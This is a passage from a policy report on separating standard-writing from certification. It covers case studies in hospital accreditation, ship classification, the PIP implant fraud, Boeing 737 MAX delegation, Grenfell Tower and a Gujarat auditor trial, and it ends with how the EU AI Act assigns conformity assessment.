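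This comparison is unusually useful for studying role separation because state inspectors apply rules that CMS wrote, while the private bodies apply their own. If combining the roles had a large effect, good or bad, some of it might appear here. But the two groups also differ in who pays the inspector, and hospitals choose which group to join. The Joint Commission objected that 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, while 66% of its own had more, according to *Joint Commission responds to study* in Becker's Hospital Review. The adjustments account for size, but they may miss other differences between small rural hospitals and the rest.

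Other research is more favourable to accreditation. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits, five found no benefit and none reported overall harm. Pellegrini (2019), replying to the *BMJ* study in a column for surgeons, counted 135 favourable results among 170 published articles. A count like this gives weak and strong studies equal weight. Some of the evidence also comes from the accreditor. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) compared accredited and other hospitals on 16 measures of care. Four of its five authors worked for the Joint Commission, which writes the standards and sells the accreditation, and so had an interest in a favourable result.

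Both the Joint Commission and the government have made reforms. In January 2026 the Joint Commission cut its standards from 1,551 to 774 and opened them to the public, according to Katten's *The Joint Commission's 2025 Accreditation Overhaul*. Some of the new requirements are much broader. For fire safety equipment, a single requirement to maintain essential equipment "in safe operating condition" replaced several detailed ones, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Joint Commission Standards*. This reduces paperwork but leaves more to the judgment of inspectors, who work for the body that wrote the requirement.

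The government's changes take effect in June 2027. Private bodies will have to match their minimum standards to Medicare's conditions and show how the two correspond, according to ASHE, an association for people who run hospital buildings. They may still add stricter requirements. State inspectors will accompany private inspectors to observe their work, instead of returning later. CMS (2026) adds that people with ties to a hospital may not take part in its inspection, and that a private body with poor results must submit a public plan to correct them.

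The rule also limits consulting. Some private bodies had sold hospitals advice on how to pass inspections that the same bodies then conducted. CMS had proposed to ban such advice before a first inspection and during the year before a repeat one. Under the final rule, hospitals still pay their inspectors, but the inspectors largely lose the power to set the minimum standard. Comparing results before and after 2027 might show more about the effects of this partial separation of roles than the existing studies do.

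The Joint Commission has extended its model to AI. In 2025 it agreed with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group, to write guidance for hospitals and build a certification programme on it (Joint Commission, 2025). Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first to earn the certificate, according to Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked an AI tool from the hospital group's inventory, requested its contract, risk assessment and evaluation data, and asked staff how they used it. One nurse said she treated the tool's output as one more data point, like a blood test. Following a single tool this way can reveal a gap between policy and practice that a document review would miss.

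### Ships and the societies that class them

Classification societies have combined the two roles longer than any other body in this section. Lloyd's Register grew out of a group of London insurers who began listing the condition of ships in 1760. Today a society publishes rules for a ship's hull and machinery, approves the design, inspects the ship during construction and throughout its life, and issues a certificate that the ship is "in class". Shipbuilders and shipowners pay the society for this work. Many governments also authorise societies to check ships against international safety conventions, which the governments themselves negotiate.

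The tanker *Erika* was 24 years old when it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999, spilling about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil and polluting some 400 kilometres of coast. Corrosion had weakened the hull. The Italian classification society RINA had certified the ship under its own rules since 1998, when the owner switched from the French society Bureau Veritas. In 2008 a Paris court convicted RINA of pollution because it had been careless in renewing the ship's certificate. The court also convicted the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

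The convictions concerned how RINA inspected a worn ship and did not depend on any fault in its rules for building one. RINA could have inspected the ship just as badly if a separate body had written the same rules. A more likely cause is that the owner chooses and pays the society, so a society that orders expensive repairs may lose the ship to a competitor. This is still an inference, since inspectors can miss corrosion without commercial pressure.

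The European Union tightened its law soon after the wreck and again in Regulation 391/2009. A society that wants to work for EU governments needs recognition from the European Commission, which assesses it at least every two years. The Commission can fine a society up to 5% of its average annual turnover from the work the Regulation covers, or withdraw recognition. Shipowners and shipbuilders may not control a society, and a society may not depend substantially on one company for its revenue. When a ship changes societies, the old one must hand over the complete file, and the new one may not issue certificates until the owner has dealt with overdue inspections and repairs. This makes it harder for owners to escape a strict inspector by switching.

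The Regulation comes close to requiring that one body do both jobs. To be recognised, a society must have its own comprehensive rules for ships, or show that it can produce them, and must publish them and keep improving them through research. EU lawmakers evidently treated the ability to write good rules as a sign of competence to inspect. The societies must also consult each other and work towards harmonised rules, to limit the differences between them.

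Most large societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies, which agrees common technical requirements. The European Commission suspected the association of keeping smaller societies out of its membership and technical work, and of denying them the background documents they needed to apply its requirements. In 2009 the association promised to give them access to all three, and the Commission closed the case without finding a breach. If its suspicion was right, the harm came directly from combining the two roles, because the larger societies were using their control of the rules against competing certifiers. This resembles premise 2, in which a certifier gains from requirements that only its own tests satisfy.

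### Sorting the harms

The same body can appear under more than one cause, so sorting the individual harms makes more sense than sorting the institutions. The test is whether each harm would probably still have happened if a different body had written the rules and the funding had stayed the same.

| Harm | Who wrote the rules | Who judged | Who paid | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter against Hydrolevel, 1971 | ASME committee | The same committee, by interpretation | Members' employers | Who paid |
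| Exclusion of foreign boilers, alleged 1970 | ASME | ASME and licensed inspectors | Manufacturers | Cannot be assigned |
| Weak accounting rules before 1973 | Auditors' institute | Audit firms | Audited companies | Joined roles, in part |
| Enron's accounts, 2001 | FASB for accounts, auditors for audits | Arthur Andersen | Enron | Mainly who paid |
| S&P's delayed model updates | S&P | S&P | Issuers | Joined roles and who paid |
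| Moody's unpublished lenient standard | Moody's | Moody's | Issuers | Who paid |
| Serious hospital deficiencies missed | Private accreditors, above a federal minimum | Private accreditors | Hospitals | Cannot be assigned |
| *Erika*, 1999 | RINA, and governments by convention | RINA | Shipowner | Probably who paid |
| Smaller ship societies kept out, suspected | Larger societies | Larger societies | Shipowners and builders | Joined roles |

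Payment explains more of these harms than having one body both write the rules and judge compliance. Where combining the roles did contribute, the rule-writers or their firms also earned money from certifying. In the clearest example, S&P's control of the model mattered because issuers could take their business elsewhere. The PCAOB also combines the roles but is funded by a compulsory fee, and it has had different problems.

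These cases cannot show how often combining the two roles causes harm. They are famous because something went wrong or a court or regulator intervened, so a combined body that wrote good rules and applied them honestly would not appear in the table. A harm's place in the table also does not show which remedy would work best. For example, publishing every interpretation might have stopped Hardin's letter, although the problem began with who employed him.

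Only the creation of FASB fully took rule-writing away from the people who judged compliance. In the other cases, lawmakers and courts let one body keep both roles and relied on publication, outside supervision, limits on consulting or a compulsory fee. They may have judged that separation would achieve little, or the existing bodies may have been too useful or too powerful to break up.

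## Cases where certifiers failed although others wrote the rules

Certifiers have also failed when applying other people's rules, which is some evidence that combining the two roles is not the main danger. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved a French maker of breast implants in 1997 under rules it had not written. The approval was still in force in 2010, although the maker had been filling many of its implants with an unapproved silicone gel for more than seven years.

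### Breast implants with the wrong gel

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed the CE mark to sell its implants in the European Union, and it hired TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. EU lawmakers had written the requirements in Directive 93/42 on medical devices, and standards bodies had written the harmonised standards for quality systems, so TÜV Rheinland only had to apply them.

The Directive required TÜV to audit PIP's quality system, including a factory visit, and to examine the implant's design file. TÜV then had to inspect the company periodically to make sure it kept to the approved system. TÜV could also arrive unannounced, have implants tested and demand any records it needed, but the Directive left these steps largely to TÜV's judgment.

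According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. In those years it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and a court eventually convicted its managers. About 30,000 women in France had PIP implants, and more than 18,000 had had them removed by the time Le Quotidien du Médecin reported on the case.

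To deceive its auditors, PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel whenever they heard that an audit was coming, and they deleted purchases of it from the company's database. But they did not falsify the orders for the approved gel, which came from the American company NuSil. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, reports that these orders fell sharply from 2002 and that PIP placed none in 2004, although it made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004.

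TÜV argued that ordinary auditing would not have revealed the gap. Auditors work from samples, and they would have had to pick out one gel among several that PIP bought from NuSil, calculate how much the implants needed and allow for old stock. TÜV also said that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009. TÜV's defence has some merit for a year when purchases were low, but much less for a year with none. The French judges called the lack of purchases an obvious anomaly, and TÜV could have confirmed it by asking NuSil.

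The courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV owed the patients anything. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued it for €40,000 and lost twice before Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the Directive required. The EU court answered in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But it must act with due diligence, and once there is evidence that a device may not comply, it must take every step needed to find out. The judges added that notified bodies do this work to protect patients, but said that national law determines when patients can claim compensation. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year.

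French courts went further. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015 and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. In a parallel case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others who had not shown that they had the certified model (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) puts the award at €3,000 per woman. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV was at fault, but it sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon because the appeal judges had counted from April 2001, before the fraud began. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two 2024 rulings that also hold the certifier liable for inspections it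 should have made but did not.

The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), issued the same day as the other 2023 ruling, gives more detail on why the auditors were so lenient. Most of them came from TÜV's French sister company. They found problems, some of them large and recurring, in how PIP sterilised implants and handled complaints, but they played these down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. The French company had done business with PIP since 1997 and had grown steadily closer to it. It managed PIP's commercial dealings with the German notified body and even set the notified body's fee.

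TÜV probably would not have checked the purchase records more carefully if it had written the Directive itself. But the Directive had a weakness in that it made surprise visits optional. Manufacturers could choose their notified bodies, so a certifier had little reason to annoy a client with visits it didn't have to make. Separation helped here because EU lawmakers sold no certificates and could strengthen the rule without losing income, which fits premise 3 of the case for separation. The European Commission recommended unannounced audits in 2013, and Regulation 2017/745 now requires at least one every five years. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

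### Boeing employees who checked Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for airliners and certifies each new design, but it leaves much of the checking to the manufacturers. When it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of an aircraft met the rules. Boeing selected and managed these employees, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

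Most of the people who judged compliance therefore worked for the company they were judging, not for the organisation that wrote the rules. In ISO's terms this was close to first-party assessment, except that the result counted as the government's.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail much further.

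A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's plans for checking it were adequate. A longer investigation, published by the House transportation committee in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees with FAA authority knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents with this authority reported feeling undue pressure. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement worth more than $2.5 billion, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Because of the deception, pilots' manuals and training materials did not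 mention MCAS.

The FAA's own guidance was partly at fault because it allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would recognise certain failures and respond within a few seconds. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, pointed out that this assumption did not account for the several alarms that went off at once in the two cockpits. An honest inspector who followed the guidance could have accepted Boeing's assumption. The 2012 simulator session was the kind of evidence that should have led the FAA to reconsider its guidance. But because the testers worked for Boeing, the FAA had largely given up the direct contact between testers and rule-writers that a combined body has.

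Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It left both the rules and the certificates with the FAA and did not end delegation. Its main changes concern the employees in the middle:

- The FAA must approve each person a manufacturer selects to act for it, and it assigns its own advisers to them.
- Supervisors who pressure these employees or interfere with their work face civil penalties.
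- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical new design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot.

Boeing still pays the employees who check its work. An expert panel set up by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised their management and made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and layoff decisions. The FAA can also take work back. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, and it did not let the company resume until September 2025, and then only in alternate weeks. A private standard-setter could copy this arrangement by contract if certifiers needed its permission to use the standard and it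 had enough staff to do the checks itself temporarily.

### Grenfell Tower and the dispute over a public certifier

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower in West London spread to the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The flames spread mostly through cladding panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. In England the government writes the building regulations and the official guidance on meeting them, but the bodies that test and certify construction products for manufacturers are mostly private.

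The public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire published its final report in September 2024. It found that Arconic, which made the panels, had deliberately concealed how dangerous they were. It also blamed the British Board of Agrément, whose certificate misled builders about how the panels behaved in a fire. Arconic had withheld its worst test results from the Board, but the Board had also not insisted on the checks in its own procedures. The inquiry thought the Board incompetent and far too willing to accommodate its customers. Another certifier, which served council building inspectors, had made false statements about a widely used insulation product after relying on its manufacturer. The inquiry also found that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the certifiers, had lacked rigour.

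These certifiers mostly applied requirements that the government had written. But the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that became private in 1997, had developed the large-scale fire test for external walls that became a British Standard. Its staff also wrote BR 135, which set the criteria for passing the test, and the government's guidance referred builders to those criteria. Manufacturers then paid BRE to test their products and report whether the products met the criteria. BRE also advised the government on fire safety.

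The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that unprofessional conduct, poor reporting and a lack of scientific rigour had marred much of the Building Research Establishment's (BRE's) work on external walls since 1991. The worst example it gave was a May 2014 test of insulation made by Celotex, which builders later used on Grenfell Tower. The test wall contained fire-resistant boards in critical places so that it would pass. The Inquiry found BRE complicit in this, and BRE's report did not mention the boards.

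The result probably had little to do with BRE having written the criteria. The wall passed because somebody had rigged it, and a laboratory that had no part in writing BR 135 could just as easily have left the boards out of its report. Authorship matters more to whether someone outside BRE, writing the criteria, would have noticed sooner that manufacturers were getting unsafe systems through the test. The Inquiry's evidence cannot settle that question.

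The Inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would develop test methods, advise ministers on changes to the guidance, and test and certify products. It expected the regulator's certificates to become the leading ones in the market. The Inquiry wanted to put much of the rule-making and certification in one public body because it thought certifiers' need to please their customers had done so much harm.

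The UK government responded to the inquiry's recommendations in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025). It accepted the single regulator but refused to let it test products or issue certificates, arguing that this "would create a new conflict of interest within the regulator". It did not explain the conflict. Apps, in the *Inside Housing* commentary *Government response to Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations*, takes this to mean that a regulator that oversees certification would be policing itself if it also issued certificates.

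Letting the regulator certify products could create conflicts of interest. If a product it had certified caught fire, the regulator might have to investigate its own decision. It would also compete with the private certifiers it supervised, since the Inquiry did not propose to abolish them. To avoid similar conflicts, EU law forbids accreditation bodies from certifying.

Apps rejects the government's argument. He points out that one arm of the state often reviews another, as the National Audit Office does, so a second public body could have overseen a regulator that certifies. He argues that this would have been closer to the Inquiry's aim of freeing certification from the industry's influence. The government has itself promised to consider a separate organisation to investigate serious building safety incidents, and that organisation could deal with part of the conflict the government describes.

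The Inquiry's plan would have made certifiers independent of their clients by having the same body write the rules and certify compliance. The government kept those roles separate but left certifiers dependent on their clients. On the evidence about Grenfell, the Inquiry had the better diagnosis, because the failures it documented came from certifiers and laboratories that wanted to keep customers. Its remedy is less certain to work, because public ownership had not been enough to make BRE rigorous. The government owned BRE until 1997, and the Inquiry's criticism of its work begins in 1991.

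Neither plan was in operation by September 2026. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) repeats the refusal and lists the recommendations on the single regulator and on certification as accepted in principle and still in progress. The Building Safety Regulator became a separate public body in January 2026 and is to form the core of the new regulator, but Parliament has not yet passed the law that would create the new body.

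The government has proposed that certifiers should need a licence from the national regulator and follow a statutory code. The regulator could supervise the whole assessment process and punish misconduct, and UKAS would have a stronger role. Two consultations on product reform closed in May 2026, and the government planned to respond later in the year. It also wants people who choose or use a product to have free access to the test results behind it. This would make an omission like the one in the Celotex report easier to spot only if the published results fully described the test wall. Under these proposals, manufacturers would still hire and pay their certifiers, as Apps had complained in 2025.

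### A trial that changed who chose and paid the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, directly tested what happens when somebody else pays the certifier, which accident inquiries cannot show. They ran the test with the pollution control board of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the board. The auditors had no say in the pollution limits. The system also had apparently strong safeguards. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false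 reports could lose its licence.

Proper measurements at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, roughly $800 at the time, but factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 on average. At that price, some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran through the audits of 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

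1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
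4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same engineers also made surprise back-checks at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution in both groups.

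Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke. In back-checks, 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| Result in the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors placed between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks placed in that range | 19% | 14% |
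| All pollutants: excess of auditors' compliance rate over the back-checks' | 29 points | 5 points |
| All pollutants: average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

The trial largely rules out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest audit firms, because some firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year). Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution at factories where the pool paid it than at factories that had hired it themselves. The auditors could evidently measure pollution accurately when they had a reason to.

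Factories under the new system also polluted less. An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that their pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because nearly all the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

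The estimate for emissions is less certain than the one for false reports. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference in emissions, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are given less influence. The researchers estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and had benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures tentative. Auditors and back-checkers might also have begun to collude if the system had lasted longer than two years.

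Because the new system changed all these things together, the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would still get more work, even with a central pool and back-checks. If the researchers had assigned auditors at the old price, many could not have afforded to take the readings. Without back-checks, auditors might have simply kept a higher fee. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, and only at factories under the new system. This hints that the bonus had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise that step, so something else may have contributed.

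The pollution limits, the authority behind them and the board's powers to punish were the same in both groups. The trial is therefore strong evidence that auditors can report falsely on a large scale even when somebody else writes the standard, and that better incentives can prevent most false reporting without changing the standard. It cannot show whether auditors who also wrote the limits would have behaved worse, because neither group had such auditors.

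The PIP and Boeing cases suggest that making certifiers independent of their clients takes more than changing who pays them. PIP's auditors would have had less to lose from a harsh report if PIP could not have replaced them, but they might still have missed the gap in the gel orders. A second team arriving unannounced would have had a good chance of finding the drums of unapproved gel, because PIP hid them only when it expected an audit. At Boeing, a central pool would have achieved little as long as the people doing the checks depended on Boeing managers for their careers.

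The trial's payment rules would be easier to copy in AI than the trial as a whole. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of similar factories, far more than frontier AI has assessors or developers. Learning how a developer works also takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to get to know a complicated client. Back-checks raise a more basic difficulty because they depend on an agreed measure. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, so a large gap points to a false report. Without such a measure for "robustness", a disagreement between two teams testing a chatbot would not show that either had been lenient.

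## How the EU AI Act divides the roles

The EU AI Act assigns writing standards and checking compliance to different bodies, but it lets many companies check their own systems. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to *high-risk* AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, identifies people by their faces or controls a safety function in a medical device. Before selling such a system, the *provider*, usually the company that developed it, must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

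EU lawmakers amended the Act on 8 July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They postponed the high-risk rules because, according to the law's preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late standards and late national arrangements for conformity assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, rules for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and biometrics, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

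### How a standard gets its legal force

The Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, but does not say what that level is or how to measure it. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission described the process in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks European standards organisations to write standards on particular articles of the Act.
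2. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, drafts them. Anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry.
3. The Commission checks the finished text against the Act and its own request.
4. If the text passes, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption that it meets the requirements the standard covers.
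5. The European Parliament or a member state can still object. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission has considerable influence over the standards, although it does not draft them. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as non-voting observers, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. In its checklist, the Commission calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that others can reproduce. JTC 21 therefore has to agree on a way to measure qualities like "robust", and Kuch and Kirmes say no agreed measure exists. This may partly explain why the committee missed its deadlines of April and August 2025.

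The Commission's request also covers the conformity assessment procedure, so JTC 21 is writing a standard for assessing AI systems as well as standards for the systems themselves.

If JTC 21's standards are inadequate, the Commission can write *common specifications* to replace them. In February 2026, it had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

Premise 3 of the case for separation is that a certifier is slow to admit flaws in its own standard. The right to object helps with this problem because it belongs to the Parliament and the member states, which do not sell certificates. A notified body that finds a dangerous gap in a standard cannot object itself and would have to persuade a government to do so.

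### Who may assess their own systems

Article 43 determines who assesses a system, mainly according to why the Act treats it as high-risk. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assessment routes in detail.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider applies harmonised standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
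| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider applies only part of them | A notified body |
| Other uses the Act lists, such as education, employment and critical infrastructure | The provider |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, normally a notified body |
| AI in vehicles | Nobody under the AI Act, until lawmakers amend the vehicle rules |

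Suppose a company sells software that identifies known shoplifters by their faces. If harmonised standards cover all the requirements and the company has applied them in full, it may check its own quality management and technical documentation and sell the software without outside assessment. If it has left out part of a standard, it needs an assessment by a notified body. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the company needs one for the restricted part, according to Springlex, a website that reproduces the Act's 2024 text. Common specifications can take the place of missing standards.

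A complete standard leaves an assessor less to interpret, but someone still has to check whether the provider has followed it, and here the provider does that itself. It also decides whether it has applied the standards in full, which is the condition for avoiding outside assessment. If it is wrong, others may not notice until the software is in use.

The rule for the other listed uses is looser still. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, assesses itself even if it has not applied any standard.

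If a biometric system needs outside assessment and is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 43*. Market surveillance authorities also oversee systems that are already on sale. The same public body would therefore certify a system and later investigate complaints about it. The UK government rejected a similar combination of roles for construction products after the Grenfell Tower fire. However, the authority would not depend on the provider for its next contract.

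### What the German accreditation experts object to

Jacobs and colleagues all work for the German accreditation body DAkkS, though they write in a personal capacity. They mainly object that AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the product's own safety law requires an outside assessment. Lawmakers normally judge how dangerous a product is and then decide whether an outsider should check it. The AI Act reverses this order, and the older product laws mostly did not consider the danger AI might add.

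Under EU law, most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even in the highest risk classes. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs treatment decisions, where a mistake could kill the patient. Because medical device law does not require an outside assessment of this software, its AI is not classed as high-risk under the AI Act. The provider therefore does not have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

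Toys raise a similar problem. A toy maker that applies harmonised standards does not need an outside assessment, so on a literal reading the AI in its toys is never high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues argue for a broader reading, because Article 43 requires manufacturers who use this exemption to also apply harmonised standards covering the AI Act's requirements. That requirement would be pointless if the exemption took their products out of the high-risk category.

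A further objection is that some product laws call for a check of the product but not of the company's quality management. That may work for a pressure valve, but it works less well for an AI system that keeps learning after sale or whose behaviour is hard to predict from its design. A single inspection reveals little about how such a system will behave a year later, so the assessor also needs to know how the company monitors it and responds to problems. The Act's procedure for notified bodies covers both the company and the system, with continuing surveillance. But among the uses the Act lists, only biometric systems can go through this procedure. Providers that assess themselves check their quality management once, and their procedure has no equivalent surveillance.

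In its Digital Omnibus proposal, the Commission tried to fix part of this by adding an assessment of quality management for AI in regulated products. But the proposal also deleted a clause that required assessors to examine the system's technical documentation and, where necessary, test it. Jacobs and colleagues warn that under some product laws an assessor could then approve an AI system by looking only at the company. They analysed the proposal before lawmakers adopted the final text.

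These experts have an institutional interest in the law requiring more outside assessment, because that would give accreditation bodies more work. But the gap for custom-made devices follows from the wording of the two laws. The experts criticise the rules on certifiers' competence much less, and consider them adequate for assessing both companies and AI systems. Their criticism suggests that for many systems the more urgent question is whether any outsider checks them.

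### The first standard and the missing certifiers

On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, with procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and monitoring after sale. Following EN 18286 is now a recognised way for providers to show that they meet the parts of Article 17 it covers.

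ISO/IEC 42001, under which Anthropic, OpenAI and others are certified, does not provide this. The Commission considered it for Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable because it defines "risk" differently and its management system has a different purpose. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a threat to the company's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risk well in ISO's sense and still neglect people its system might hurt.

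EN 18286 does not change who assesses an AI system, because it applies to how a company is run. The exemption for biometrics depends on standards for the system itself, on matters such as accuracy and human oversight, and JTC 21 was still writing those in October 2026. If the high-risk rules applied today, every provider of a biometric system would need a notified body to assess the system.

There may not be any notified bodies under the Act yet. After lawmakers had agreed on the new deadlines, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, said that designation could begin only once the EU and member states had adopted further implementing acts, which it thought might happen in early 2027. On that schedule, a biometrics provider would have less than a year before the December 2027 deadline, and its certifier would have to be designated during that time. Team-NB complained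 that lawmakers had let almost two years pass largely unused.

Each delay makes the other worse. Without standards, biometrics providers cannot assess themselves, so they all need notified bodies at once, and those bodies will have to decide for themselves what an "appropriate level" of accuracy means. For a while, they would be filling in the requirements as well as checking compliance, although the Act gives them no formal power to write the law or the standards.

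### What Article 31 asks of certifiers

The European Commission's *Article 31* sets the rules on notified bodies' independence, and the Digital Omnibus left the basic division of roles unchanged. Under paragraph 4, a notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of anyone else in the supply chain with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. Paragraph 5 bars the body, its top managers and its assessors from direct involvement in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and from representing companies that do these things. It also bars them from any other activity that might compromise their judgement, particularly consultancy.

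These paragraphs would stop a certifier from helping a client build a system and then approving it. They do not address the ordinary commercial pressure on certifiers. A provider that needs a notified body may choose any of them and pays the one it chooses, as PIP did when it hired TÜV Rheinland.

Paragraph 12 requires notified bodies to take part directly in European standards organisations, be represented there, or make sure that they know the relevant standards and keep up to date with them. The Act therefore clearly permits certifiers to help write standards but does not require them to. It is difficult to argue that paragraph 5's general ban on compromising activities covers drafting, because lawmakers who regarded drafting as a conflict of interest would probably not have listed it as a way to comply.

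The Act therefore requires certifiers to be independent of their clients but allows them to help write the standards they apply. This combines the two roles much less than a private scheme in which one company controls both the standard and the certification, because a notified body on JTC 21 has to persuade other members, and the Commission then checks the resulting standard.

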